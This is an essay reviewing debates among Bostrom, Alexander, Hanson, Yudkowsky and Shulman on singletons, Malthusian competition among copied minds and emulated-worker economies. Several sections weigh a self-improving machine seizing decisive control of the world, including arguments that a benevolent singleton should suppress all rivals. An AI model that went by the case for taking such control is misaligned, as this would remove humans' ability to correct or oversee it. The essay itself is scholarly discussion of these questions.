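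### Why rich agents could still lose

Bostrom argues that today's comfort depends on two things that could change. Most people do not want as many children as possible (few men donate all the sperm they can), and human reproduction is slow. Culture can change what people want fairly quickly. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, average nine children per woman. Ems would reproduce much faster than humans, because a copy is an adult from the start and their numbers could double in days or less. If one em and all its copies doubled daily, they would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe within nine months. Settling space could not keep up with this growth, and a government that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt.

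This explains why ems might be poor, but not why they would stop playing. One objection is that animals play and display even at subsistence, and that display is useful. A peacock's tail reliably signals health because a sick bird could not maintain it, and art or wit may work the same way.

Bostrom doubts that this would save them. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and ems need not reproduce sexually. An auditor might also verify a mind's abilities more efficiently by inspecting it directly than by reading its poems. Some costly signals, such as gang violence or destroying property to win prestige, have little value in themselves. So we cannot count on art's usefulness to preserve it, though art might still survive.

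Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their pleasures "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing. Suppose they start with 99 percent of all wealth, and it grows by only 4 percent a year because they spend part of their income on living well. The fitness-maximisers start with the other 1 percent, spend nothing on pleasure, and grow their wealth by 5 percent a year. After about 480 years the two groups are equally rich, and after 1,000 years the eudaemonic agents own less than 1 percent of all wealth.

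The non-maximisers have kept their property and are much richer than when they started. Bostrom distinguishes this outcome from extinction, though he doubts that they could defend their property indefinitely against such powerful neighbours. Even if they could, he would call the result a disaster, because the rest of the world's resources could have supported good lives but did not. It is a disaster only compared with what might have been, though, and someone who compared it with the present could reasonably call it a success, especially if the maximisers' lives were worth something too.

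### Why Bostrom thinks it takes a singleton

One response would be to stop fitness-maximisers from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but minds also change through learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules. Ruling out every dangerous change might require a static society that bans experiment, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread. Bostrom sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical.

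Bostrom prefers changing incentives to banning outsourcing, which is often the most efficient way to work. He suggests taxing it and subsidising eudaemonic minds. In the example above, once the two groups are equally rich, taking half a percent of the maximisers' wealth each year and giving it to the eudaemonic agents would let both grow at 4.5 percent, so neither would displace the other. He would leave harmless maximisers alone because some, such as unconscious robots that own property, might increase the resources available to everyone else.

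People who value a good life might be expected to pay for it themselves, without a subsidy. Bostrom gives three reasons why this may fail:

- powerful maximisers could steal from eudaemonic agents, or lobby for laws that favour themselves
- eudaemonic agents or their descendants could lose their values, with too few converts coming the other way
- a million people might all want such beings to exist in the far future, yet each would leave the expense to the others

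A single country could introduce the tax, but it would face the same problem as a single person. If a neighbour started out equally rich but consisted only of maximisers growing at 5 percent, it would be about 120 times as rich as the taxing country after 1,000 years. The taxing country would become less important, or foresee this and drop the tax early. A singleton has no neighbours, so it can grow more slowly than its maximum rate without being overtaken.

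Bostrom considers one way eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning a singleton. In a general war over resources, agents that could permanently commit to an alliance could bargain for a place on the winning side. He calls this a costly and risky detour, since the victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton. But if a lasting alliance or a self-enforcing moral code counts as a singleton, the claim that "only a singleton could control evolution" comes close to saying that only lasting worldwide coordination could. That is plausible, but it is a weak argument for putting any particular ruler in charge.

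The tax on outsourcing is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's "subtle enforcer". To collect it, a government must know everywhere which parts of a mind its owner has rented. In space, Bostrom suggests, the singleton could give every settler a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It could also postpone wide settlement until it had the technology to guarantee its own stability. Hanson's fear that a world government would keep people at home therefore has some basis.

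Bostrom does not claim that either dystopia is likely. He says we have no strong reason for or against assuming that competition leads to one by default. Even if it does, and only a singleton could prevent it, he considers whether to promote a singleton now a separate question, because a singleton might let an oppressive regime become global and permanent.

### Poor workers and rich owners

Bostrom returned to the subject ten years later, in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on multipolar scenarios. According to *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading guide to the book, such a scenario may arise naturally, or people may create one for safety. The chapter relies more on economics. If machines can do nearly every job and copying them is cheap, wages fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be far below what keeps a human alive. The United States had about 26 million horses in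 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors took over their work.

Unlike horses, people own capital. It earns roughly 30 percent of the world's income today, and if machines count as capital and do all the work, its share approaches 100 percent. Humans who kept their capital could become extremely rich without earning wages. They could also vote to share the gains. Bostrom thinks one country could then give every human on Earth a generous income while spending proportionally no more than many countries now spend on foreign aid. So a multipolar world might contain a small, rich human population and a vast population of machine workers at subsistence. Whether that world was good would depend mostly on whether the workers were conscious and, if so, what their lives were like.

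The chapter also qualifies the earlier pessimism about property. Bostrom imagines clans that each begin with some wealth. Some spend it all, and others have so many children or copies that their members end up destitute. A third group grows more slowly than its capital, so its members become steadily richer. If a government taxes these careful clans to support everyone else's offspring, all clans approach subsistence together. Secure property can therefore keep part of the population out of the Malthusian condition, but sharing wealth without limiting reproduction spreads it.

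Bostrom is still not confident that humans would keep their share of wealth. A machine that combines capital with superior skill might earn higher returns than a human who has only capital, so the human share could shrink, as in the example of the eudaemonic agents. He opens the chapter by recalling how menacing a single superintelligence could be, but he concludes that even a stable multipolar world would not guarantee an attractive outcome, and returns to the problem of keeping a single superintelligence safe.

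### Moloch and the gardener

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) turns Bostrom's argument into a general theory of what is wrong with civilisation. Moloch is an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it would prefer something else. His 14 examples include arms races, cancer, sweatshops and the United States Congress.

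In the clearest example, rats arrive on an empty island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Their numbers grow until food is scarce. One sect gives up art to spend longer looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations, no rat makes art, and the rats are as hungry as before. Alexander thinks that wherever people compete for one thing and can gain an advantage by sacrificing another, everyone has to make the sacrifice and nobody ends up ahead.

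Bostrom's outsourcers become the extreme case, in which competitors give up consciousness last. Alexander also explains why life is not already terrible. He lists four restraints: spare resources, the physical limits of bodies, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. An Ethiopian coffee plantation cannot treat its workers too badly, because they would leave. Once a robot can pick the coffee, the owner no longer needs them to stay. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three restraints. It may improve coordination, but a superintelligence could overpower any group that tried to coordinate against it.

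Alexander rejects local refuges for much the same reason as Bostrom, since outsiders who give up more to compete will eventually overrun them. He therefore wants "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He expects a machine that can improve itself to become so much more capable than its rivals that it could suppress all competition, and he hopes it will share our values. He also notes that competitors would not stop at 99.99999 percent of the universe. A ruler with strange aims could leave us one galaxy and lose almost nothing, but in a competitive world nobody can make that decision for everyone.

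Alexander recognises the danger of central rule. He describes politics as a trade-off between tyranny and failures of coordination, and mentions Stalin. But he also says that a monarch stands outside all competition, which is wrong about human monarchs, who must keep the loyalty of generals and officials. A machine that needed no helpers might stand outside it. His solution therefore needs such a machine to take a decisive lead, so that it isn't just another competitor, and to care about human values, so that it doesn't become the tyrant he wants to avoid.

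Alexander's 14 examples probably don't all support his forecast, either. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* distinguishes ordinary failures of cooperation from races in which selection operates. In a single prisoner's dilemma, two people who each act in their own interest do worse than if they had cooperated, but nothing then makes their situation even worse. The rats, capitalism and cancer fit Alexander's description of a process that keeps getting worse, but the failings of Congress don't, so they are poor evidence about the long-term future of the universe.

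Other critics think he exaggerates how harsh competition is. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that he apparently assumes people are 100 percent selfish, and that lowering this to 95 percent would make the picture much brighter. That may well be enough to keep a lake clean, but it would help the rats less, because if generosity uses any resources, the less generous sect gains on the others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) traces the despair to an assumption of nearly perfect competition, an objection that applies to the rats too. When competition is imperfect, an agent can waste some resources on art and still survive.

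A small amount of coordination might also help a lot. *Moloch*, a reply to Alexander from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that the dystopia is much less bad if the workers are unconscious and their owners are human. Although unconscious workers would be a disaster if they replaced everyone, they are welcome if they spare conscious beings from drudgery and people receive the proceeds.

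### Value change as a problem of regulation

Hanson (2014), in *Regulating Infinity*, quotes both Bostrom and Alexander and treats them as proposing a new purpose for regulation, to stop values from changing. He sets this beside older disputes about how much governments should regulate. Some problems do call for regulation, but regulators can become corrupt, be controlled by those they regulate, or slow innovation. He recalls that around 1900 many people heard that the efficient scale of organisation and control was growing fast, and that nations which did not keep up would fall behind. Some nations went on to build totalitarian states.

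Hanson finds a similar pair of claims in the new argument. Its supporters say that a superintelligent ruler would make us better off, and that one will probably take over anyway, so we may as well use it to solve the problem of changing values. He thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely.

Hanson grants that there is a problem, which he describes as conflict between generations. If people live longer, more generations will overlap. If society changes faster, each generation's values will differ more from the last, and advertising, schooling or direct changes to the brain may make values easier to alter. Older people will therefore find more to dislike in the young. But he does not think it obvious that this leads to descendants who share almost nothing with us. He thinks we lack the coordination to control value change usefully, and he is not sure that the gains would outweigh the substantial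 drawbacks even if we had it.

Hanson's comparison fits the all-work scenario fairly well, since a generation that gave up play for work might horrify its grandparents without being worse off. It fits the outsourcer scenario badly, because a world without consciousness contains no younger generation to defend the change, and Bostrom worries that nobody in that world will have any values at all.

The history of totalitarianism gives us reason to doubt that a singleton would be benevolent, and to expect heavy losses if it were not. It provides little evidence about how good life would be under unrestrained competition.

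### How likely is the bad outcome?

Bostrom claims only that competition might end in worthless lives, which is all his argument shows. Alexander goes further, writing that as technology approaches infinity, the limit of these traps is "very bad".

The weakest step in Bostrom's argument is the assumption that minds without consciousness or pleasure would produce more. He concedes that modules may have to be made to fit one another, in which case the most efficient unit might be about as complex as a human mind. Even if the best design were very different, selection would preserve consciousness if it comes with any system that plans and learns well enough to compete, but nobody knows whether it does.

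Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slave-owners often paid their slaves wages and treated them well because rewards got more skilled work out of them than beatings did. This evidence about pleasure comes from humans, so it does not settle whether a designed mind would work best when it enjoys the work or would need neither rest nor reward.

The size of the handicap also matters. In the earlier example, living well reduced annual growth by one percentage point. If it reduced growth by only a hundredth of a point, the maximisers would need about 48,000 years to catch up. Growth of 5 percent a year cannot last that long, since in under 4,000 years it would multiply wealth by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At that point the eudaemonic agents would still own over 98 percent of all wealth. A small handicap would therefore eliminate them only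 if competition continued after growth had stopped, for instance through war or theft.

A mere possibility can still justify a risk, depending on how bad the alternatives are. Suppose that competition leads to a worthless future with probability q and otherwise to one worth 40, while a benevolent singleton is worth 100 and a bad one −50, as before. If q is zero, the chance of benevolence has to be at least 0.6 for the singleton to be worth trying. If q is one half, one way to express Bostrom's agnosticism, the required chance is 0.47. The required chance falls below one in three, the earlier figure for a worthless alternative, only if the competitive future is worth less than zero. If that future is a world of suffering workers worth −50, the same as the bad singleton, any chance of benevolence is enough.

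## The 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about singletons directly over two days in November 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, during a longer debate about how fast a machine could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments. "Foom" is their word for self-improvement too fast for anyone to react to.

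### Hanson's warning about total war

Hanson was responding to two scenarios. Yudkowsky had imagined a state becoming the first to run human researchers as software, with a lead of one day. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, the researchers might accelerate themselves to 100,000 times human speed within an hour, and to a million times an hour later. The state could publish its method but would have to trust that no partner was holding back a further trick. Shulman had added that any American or Chinese president who understood such a lead would nationalise the firm that had it. Idealists might also use the lead to disarm the world's dictatorships, knowing that the likely alternative was a race to burn the cosmic commons.

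In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson answered that every new technology has winners and losers, so people can describe any new technology as a race and any race as a war. He defined a total war as a conflict in which one side believes the other will accept only total victory. That side then refuses all cooperation, allows itself little dissent or luxury, and puts everything into growing and fighting, though it may not attack until the end. He warned that if any substantial group expects such a war, that expectation can bring it about.

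Suppose, for example, that two laboratories get 10 each if both share their work and 3 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A laboratory that expects the other to share with probability q gets 10q from sharing and 8q + 3(1 − q) from racing, so it should share only if q is above 0.6. Mutual sharing and mutual racing are both stable, but a rumour that one laboratory is racing could push the other's q below 0.6 and start a race.

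Yudkowsky replied that such prophecies are self-fulfilling only for some technologies. If progress is smooth, nobody can dominate even by keeping secrets. If it is steeper, a secretive group can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. If there are cliffs, one discovery might let its owner take over the world even after years of honest sharing. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and machine intelligence had a cliff. In the example, a cliff would raise the lone racer's payoff from 8 to something like 1,000, and racing would then be the better choice whatever the other laboratory did.

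Under this distinction, people are sometimes right to believe in a race, but Hanson also worried about those who are wrong. He pointed to a "vast graveyard" of wasteful government projects whose backers had insisted that their region must win some technological contest. Hanson allowed that someone might show machine intelligence to be different from other technologies, and said he was still waiting for the argument. A later reader, commenting on the post's summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Singletons Rule OK*, overstated his position by finding it remarkable that he seemed so confident that superintelligence was like any other technology.

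### Why Yudkowsky finds the alternative abhorrent

In his reply, *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky distinguishes having the power to take over from using it. He calls a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to give somebody the option of becoming a singleton. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would use that option to seize everything, including the atoms in our bodies, while a machine with other aims might leave people alone. He cannot understand why Hanson recoils from the idea of a singleton, because he considers a future without one the "obviously abhorrent" one.

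One of his reasons is waste. If many independent agents can attack one another, they all have to spend heavily on defence and deterrence. In the simplest economic model of a contest, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and n equal rivals together spend

(n − 1)/n

of whatever they are fighting over. That is half of it with two rivals and 90 percent with ten.

One reader objected that we already live among agents who can attack each other, and that even a tropical rainforest looks peaceful. Another replied that a tree grows a trunk to get its leaves above its competitors, and bark as armour against insects. So the resources spent on conflict are easy to overlook. But the contest model assumes that everything can be seized, whereas most states today spend only a few percent of their income on armed forces, presumably because conquering a neighbour is seldom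 worthwhile. How much a multipolar world would waste depends on how well its members could protect their property.

Yudkowsky also cites Hanson's papers on the race for unowned stars. The two largely agree about what the race would be like. Yudkowsky calls it "a vision of futility" because resources that could have supported happy, safe people having "complex fun" would go into seizing more resources. He wants central property rights, a remedy an economist might choose because it would let the universe be sold to the highest bidder.

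Yudkowsky's last reason, which would apply even if everyone were rich, is that any world that succeeds in banning slavery or child abuse must have some way to stop people from doing certain things with their own computers. He imagines that without one, a software descendant of the serial killer Lawrence Bittaker could own a star, run a septillion (10^24) captive minds on its power, and defend it against all rescuers. That would be about ten trillion captives for every human who has ever lived.

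Russell, the commenter who suggested that we might already live in a singleton, said that a hundred concerned neighbours could force the killer to stop by pointing lasers at him, each powered by a whole star. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what he was doing, since nobody can detect torture from the light that reflects off the outside. Russell said that a healthy society could check roughly what its members used their resources for, and that the killer would need subcontractors, who would leave a trace. Shulman doubted that the neighbours would act, because settlers whom selection had shaped only to spread would not punish him if they lost anything by it. Russell suggested that they could take some of the killer's property as compensation.

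Russell's neighbours would have to inspect every star system and agree on what to punish. That arrangement comes close to the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom counts as a singleton. A central power would need the same inspections. Yudkowsky says that some possible singletons would not "even meddle in your destiny unseen", but one that reliably prevented secret torture would at least have to look inside everyone's computers. If the singleton itself were the torturer, no outside power would be left to use force against it.

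### A weaker demand and a fallback

Yudkowsky concludes that a satisfactory future needs, "if not a singleton", certain stable global properties strong enough to prevent the race for unowned resources, the decline of most agents into mere replicators, and torture in private star systems. In principle, such properties could hold with nobody in charge, for instance if everyone who ever reached the stars happened to be decent and stayed that way.

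The requirement that these properties be "global" is difficult to meet. With about 4 × 10^20 stars within reach, a safeguard that failed at only one star in a billion would still leave sadists in control of 400 billion stars. On the total view, good lives around the other stars could easily outweigh this. But Yudkowsky wants the worst things never to happen, and for that aim no failure rate above zero is acceptable. How closely the global properties must resemble a singleton therefore depends partly on how one weighs extreme suffering against ordinary happiness.

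He also has a fallback in case no machine can improve itself quickly enough to take over. Uploaded human minds could set up a "centralized Constitutional operating system" in which a majority vote controls the root account, the account that can change anything on a computer. Such a constitution could be much stronger than an ordinary government, because the minds would live in software and a forbidden program would not run.

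Voting would be harder to arrange, because ems can copy themselves. If every copy had a vote, a faction with 1 percent of the electorate that doubled daily while nobody else made copies would have a majority within a week. Elsewhere in the post Yudkowsky mentions a root account that needs 80 percent of the vote, but that threshold would delay the faction by only two more days. Before the copying began, the constitution would have to limit it or give each family of copies a single vote. Limits on copying would also be the way to keep incomes above subsistence, so a majority could use this fallback to prevent a Malthusian future.

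### What Hanson granted

Hanson posted *Stuck In Throat* on the same day as Yudkowsky's reply. He restates Yudkowsky's position in his own words:

- a machine that can redesign itself may go from much stupider than a human to much smarter in less than a week
- nobody can then contain it, and it will take over the world if it wants to
- nobody knows what it wants without a careful proof
- if nobody can prevent every other attempt, the only reasonable strategy is to be first with a machine whose aims are known and well chosen

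Hanson says he does not disagree with the last of these. He questions the premises, especially a growth rate (a doubling every hour, for example) so far beyond past trends that rivals would have no time to react. He also asks whether the makers could slow the machine down as it approached human level and examine its goals, and whether faster brain emulations could keep track of it. The two therefore differ on strategy mainly because they differ about facts. Hanson even told Yudkowsky that he might well join his coalition, given Yudkowsky's assumptions.

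Hanson addressed singletons themselves in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that if people could choose the kind of singleton, it is "not obvious that we would not want a singleton". He was claiming only that we cannot dismiss such a singleton out of hand, not that it would be better than competition. He added that he was not assuming a friendly machine was impossible, although he could not be sure without a clearer idea of what "friendly" meant. He was also "quite wary" of the total war that creating a singleton might require.

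James Miller, who contributed a guest post to the debate, thought Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts might not conflict. Hanson predicted that no group would dominate soon after the first ems, while Yudkowsky described the world after an explosion of machine intelligence. If many years separate the two events, both could be right. That might resolve the disagreement about what will happen, but it leaves open which kind of world would be better.

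### Is seeking a singleton an act of war?

Yudkowsky had asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", a plan made in advance for what to do if an unwelcome belief turns out to be true. The belief here was that one project really could take over. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win or, failing that, to help those who most shared his values win. Yudkowsky did not think this was a line of retreat. He had expected Hanson to look for ways to avoid the war, such as regulations that slowed down AI in favour of human enhancement, though he was careful not to endorse that example.

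Hanson then described building such a machine as a declaration of total war. He granted that its builders might recruit as large a coalition as possible, tell the machine not to favour them, and believe that rival projects had forced them to act, but he stood by the description.

Yudkowsky went through Hanson's definition of total war point by point. He did not believe all his dealings with the world were zero-sum, since he cooperated with it whenever he shopped at a supermarket. He was happy to accept dissent and luxury. He also said that in a total war somebody should at some point get stabbed in the throat, whereas he had only discussed large jumps in capability, and Hanson had brought up war. He compared Hanson to a libertarian who overhears some socialists talking about the economy and accuses them of wanting babies to starve, because he believes their policy would lead to that.

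Yudkowsky is right about his own attitude by Hanson's definition, but Hanson was mainly concerned with how everyone else would react. He compared the project to a man stepping on an ant. The ant might see this as total war even if the man hardly tries, and if the man has badly underestimated the ant, he could be "in for a world of hurt". So if machines cannot take over easily, projects that announce a plan for them to do so could provoke a serious conflict and gain nothing.

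Another reader argued that there need be no war if the machine treats its makers and everyone else alike, because outsiders would then lose nothing by surrendering. They would have to believe this, however. Let r be the chance that outsiders give to the machine's being benevolent, and suppose they can stop the project by a fight that costs K. With B, T and M as before (the values of a benevolent singleton, a bad one and the future without either), they will prefer to fight if

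r < (M − K − T)/(B − T)

With B = 100, T = −50, M = 20 and K = 10, they fight if r is below 0.4. The founders might honestly put the chance of benevolence at 0.9 while outsiders put it at 0.3. The two groups could then go to war over this disagreement even if they wanted the same future for humanity. Good intentions will therefore not prevent a war unless the founders can prove them to outsiders.

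Yudkowsky had partly addressed this problem. He proposed that a friendly machine should aim at "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He argued that projects with such an aim are more likely to cooperate than projects that pursue rival political goals, such as libertarianism and social democracy. This removes a reason for altruists to race against each other, but it does not help outsiders check what a project is really building.

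### The fear of absolute power

The commenter Chris predicted that a tyrant would eventually capture any singleton, and described the fear of government as perhaps his only phobia. He cited Lord Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Democratic control did not reassure him, because people can lead a democracy to disaster too. He also saw no reason to expect that whoever wrote the first constitution would turn down a crown, as George Washington had. He preferred contending powers and "lots of incidental casualties" to any singleton he could think of.

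Yudkowsky answered that "Acton is for humans". He admitted that building a friendly machine and trusting the humans who set it up would not be simple, but he said that keeping the machine from acquiring the specifically human tendency to be corrupted by power would be as easy as "not growing pizza on a palm tree". Humans presumably have this tendency because ancestors who used power for themselves left more descendants, and a machine need not share that history.

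This is a fair reply about the machine's character, but it addresses only part of what Chris feared. An incorruptible singleton would still be dangerous if its makers gave it the wrong aims from the start, and Yudkowsky himself says that trusting the makers is not simple. His fallback is more vulnerable to corruption, because the voters who control the root account are copies of human minds, to which Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt fully applies.

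A different reader opposed singletons for a less political reason. The reader argued that if nobody can build a friendly machine, trying to build one leads to a machine with alien aims, and a bleak life on the frontier "sure beats being a paperclip". This is the comparison between M and T again, with p close to zero. Another reader worried that a civilisation with no rivals would grow lazy and collapse when it finally met aliens or a rebellion. A singleton could keep up its defences anyway, but this would use some of the resources Yudkowsky hoped to save.

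### Shulman's three differences

Shulman suggested in the comments that part of the disagreement was about values. He listed three differences he thought he saw between the two men.

Shulman first said that Hanson seemed to object to happy slaves who prefer to serve, and to call them "zombies", yet appeared to prefer a world of obsessive replicators. Shulman found this hard to explain if Hanson was a preference utilitarian, someone who judges outcomes by how far they satisfy the wishes of those affected. Both kinds of being have a single overriding wish that they did not choose. If anything, the servants should do better by this standard. At a stable colonisation front, only one seed per colony founds another colony on average, so a replicator who wants countless descendants will usually be disappointed, while a servant can serve all day. Someone could still object that a master designed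 the servants' wishes for his own benefit, but that objection assumes that something besides satisfied preferences matters.

Shulman then contrasted total and average welfare. He argued that competition might support a larger population over time, even after burning much of the cosmic commons, while a singleton could restrict numbers. But he added that a singleton could use the same resources to let fewer beings live longer and think faster. Ten minds running at ten times normal speed have as much experience in a year as a hundred ordinary minds, so someone who counts total experience need not regret the smaller population. By that measure, there is a loss only if the singleton leaves resources idle or uses them badly. Shulman thought that in practice population limits would probably reduce the satisfaction of preferences.

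Finally, Shulman thought that Hanson was more committed to his present ethical view, and that Yudkowsky gave a higher probability to changing his own mind if he knew more and thought for longer.

Hanson said that he was not taking a moral position, only expressing mild horror at encouraging total war, and that he had expected others to share that horror. Shulman said that they did, but that accurate discussion had offsetting benefits. The three differences are therefore one observer's guesses, and Hanson accepted none of them.

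Hanson was also replying to a reader called Roko, who suggested that economists associate competition with good results because the competitors they study are human beings, restrained by families, friends and reputations. Economists then expect equally good results from competition between agents without those restraints. This may be true of some economists, but it fits Hanson badly, since he had worked out in detail how harsh a race between unrestrained colonists would be.

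### Can a singleton be undone?

Shulman also concluded from the third difference that we should lean towards a singleton if we are unsure what is good. He argued that a good outcome requires a singleton on many moral views, and that a singleton can dissolve itself if competition turns out to be better, while nobody can recall a wave of colonising replicators. This is the best argument for a singleton in the exchange, because it does not require us to know what a good future looks like.

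Suppose the singleton's future is better with probability u, and that the better future is worth 100 points and the other 20. Choosing competition now is worth 20u + 100(1 − u). A singleton can first find out which future is better and, if it is competition, dissolve itself with only a small loss from the delay, say 1 point. Starting with a singleton is then worth 100u + 99(1 − u), which is higher whenever u is above about 1.2 percent, so even a convinced supporter of competition should want to begin with a singleton.

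But that assumes the singleton will certainly dissolve itself when it should. If it does so only with probability d, the value of starting with a singleton becomes

100u + (1 − u)(99d + 20(1 − d))

For someone who puts the chance that the singleton's future is better at one in four (u = 0.25), competition is worth 80, and the singleton is worth at least as much only if d is at least 0.68. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether rulers with absolute power would give it up.

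In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a later post in the same debate, Yudkowsky pictured a machine that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like the laws of nature, and vanish when nobody needed it any more. For this reason he thought it unfair to call it "a God to rule over us all". Hanson kept using similar language, and a reader quoted in *[Link] Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* objected to his phrase "obsession with making a god to rule us all (well)". But Yudkowsky also said that this picture was only the guess of a human mind, and that he might not program it directly into the machine. So the machine would dissolve itself only if it concluded that it should.

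A singleton with the wrong values most needs to dissolve, but may be the least likely to do so. If its makers gave it no doubts about those values, it will see no reason to step down, and by definition nobody else can force it to. Shulman's argument is therefore strong for a singleton that remains uncertain about ethics itself, but weak for one whose founders were already sure.

The contrast is also less sharp before anyone settles space. Independent powers on one planet can still form a singleton later, and a singleton cannot reverse its decision to let settlers leave once they are beyond its reach. Moral uncertainty most directly supports delaying colonisation. A treaty might achieve this if it could be enforced on every power capable of leaving, but it would also face Hanson's problem of catching settlers who slip away early.

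Moral uncertainty can even favour having many powers. If there are ten plausible moral views and a singleton adopts one at random, there is a 90 percent chance that the whole universe follows the wrong one. If ten civilisations each adopt a different view and keep equal shares, one tenth of the universe is certain to go well. The expected value is the same if value adds up, so the choice depends on how much one would give up to avoid losing everything, and on whether the civilisations could keep their shares without spending most of them on defence.

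## An economy of emulated workers at subsistence

Yudkowsky's fallback was a society of uploaded minds under a constitution that could limit copying. Hanson had been writing since 1994 about what uploaded minds might do without such a constitution. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, collects his conclusions and is his most detailed account of a Malthusian future.

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson assumes that within a century or so engineers will be able to make emulated people, or ems, by scanning human brains in fine detail, and that each em will think and feel much as the original person did. He applies standard economics, physics and psychology to a world full of ems, down to details such as cooling pipes and swear words. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis will be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations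 if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent whether they hold or not.

One of those assumptions is that ems arrive before anyone builds an equally capable machine from scratch. Hanson informally asked researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and their answers implied that such a machine was centuries away. That timeline looks much less plausible now than it did in 2016. But most of the economics applies to any worker that is cheap to copy, and the moral question remains if those workers can feel.

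### Why wages fall to the cost of a computer

In Alexander's example, a company needs a thousand programmers. It could look for a thousand people, or find one brilliant, hard-working programmer and run a thousand copies of her. Its competitors can do the same, so skilled labour stops being scarce.

Suppose the hardware for one em costs $100 a year and employers pay $150. Each new copy earns $50 more than it costs, so people keep making copies until the wage falls to $100. This is the Malthusian model with the hardware cost as the subsistence income. If better hardware halves that cost, the wage falls to $50.

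As in Bostrom's multipolar scenario, most humans would live richly on their capital rather than wages. Hanson assumes for most of the book that the em economy doubles every month. A $1,000 investment that kept pace would be worth about $4 million after a year. Alexander pictures these humans as "a sort of doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" whose spending on a cheeseburger could keep thousands of ems in luxury for life.

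Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics, disputes Hanson's predicted growth rate in a list of ten objections on Econlib. Hanson defends the rate by arguing that factories today take roughly one to three months to produce machines worth as much as the ones they contain. He also argues that growth has sped up sharply before, since the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years since industrialization. Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce materials, would slow the factories down, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. In a follow-up on Econlib (2016), he says Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence such a claim needs.

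Caplan is probably right that three past eras are too few to support a forecast that the economy would double every month, but emulated workers' wages hardly depend on the growth rate. Copying a mind is much faster than building a computer for it to run on, so workers would outnumber well-paid jobs at almost any rate of growth. Slower growth would mainly hurt the human investors.

### How ems work, rest and end

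Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs. They would have the ability and drive of Olympic medallists or heads of state, and they would love their work. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so the era may last only a year or two of calendar time but feel like millennia to the ems.

Ems spend most of their time in virtual reality, where a beautiful apartment costs little more than a bare room. They never go hungry, fall ill or have to clean, but they are short of time, because an hour of leisure uses as much hardware as an hour of work and they have to earn the rent for both. Hanson expects most ems to work for half or more of their waking hours.

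Copying could also reduce the time ems spend resting. A hospital could let an em surgeon sleep for one night and then save its state. The em would operate until it tired, and the hospital would then delete it and start a fresh copy from the saved state for the next operation, so no copy would need to sleep again. Hanson calls a copy made for a short task a "spur", and he thinks most ems would be spurs at any moment. Some would retire to a slower speed when the task was done, and others would end.

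Similarly, an em could take every day off while its employer makes a thousand copies of it each morning that work for 24 hours and then end. Every copy remembers a life of constant holiday, although 1,000 of every 1,001 days that these ems live are working days. If a working day has a value of −1 to the em living it and a day off has a value of 10, the total is −990 a day. If a working day has a value of 1, the total is 1,010. Hanson notes that most ems will remember plenty of recent leisure, but that is little evidence of how well they live, which depends almost entirely on what the work feels like.

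Retirement is cheap for an em willing to slow down. In Alexander's example, running at human speed costs $100 a year and running at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents. An em with $10 in the bank at 1 percent interest could therefore retire forever. But it would experience only one week every twenty years, and if the age of em lasted two years, it would experience less than a day of that age.

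### The dream time

In his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argues that our wealth is unusual and life near subsistence is normal. The title comes from the Aboriginal Australian idea of a sacred time when a society's values and laws took shape.

Hanson's argument, like Assadi's, begins with physical limits. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, yet our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Hanson expects that once growth slows, groups that have many children, such as the Hutterites and the Mormons, will bring income per person back to near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it.

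Hanson calls the present a dream because wealth lets people act on false beliefs and survive. A poor farmer who is wrong about when to sow may starve, but a rich society can spend vast sums on medicine that does not make it healthier and schooling that does not make it more productive. He thinks we evolved to show off more in good times, when there is a surplus to invest in allies and reputation, and that we now live in constant good times. We also face drugs, stories and advertisements much more potent than any our ancestors met. His clearest example of maladaptive behaviour is that rich people have few children.

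"Maladaptive" here means only that people with a habit leave fewer descendants. A couple who stop at two children and spend their evenings listening to music may still be right about what is good for them. The essay gives reasons to expect poverty to return but hardly any reason to welcome it. Its claim that our distant descendants will be "basically happy" is a single sentence with no supporting argument.

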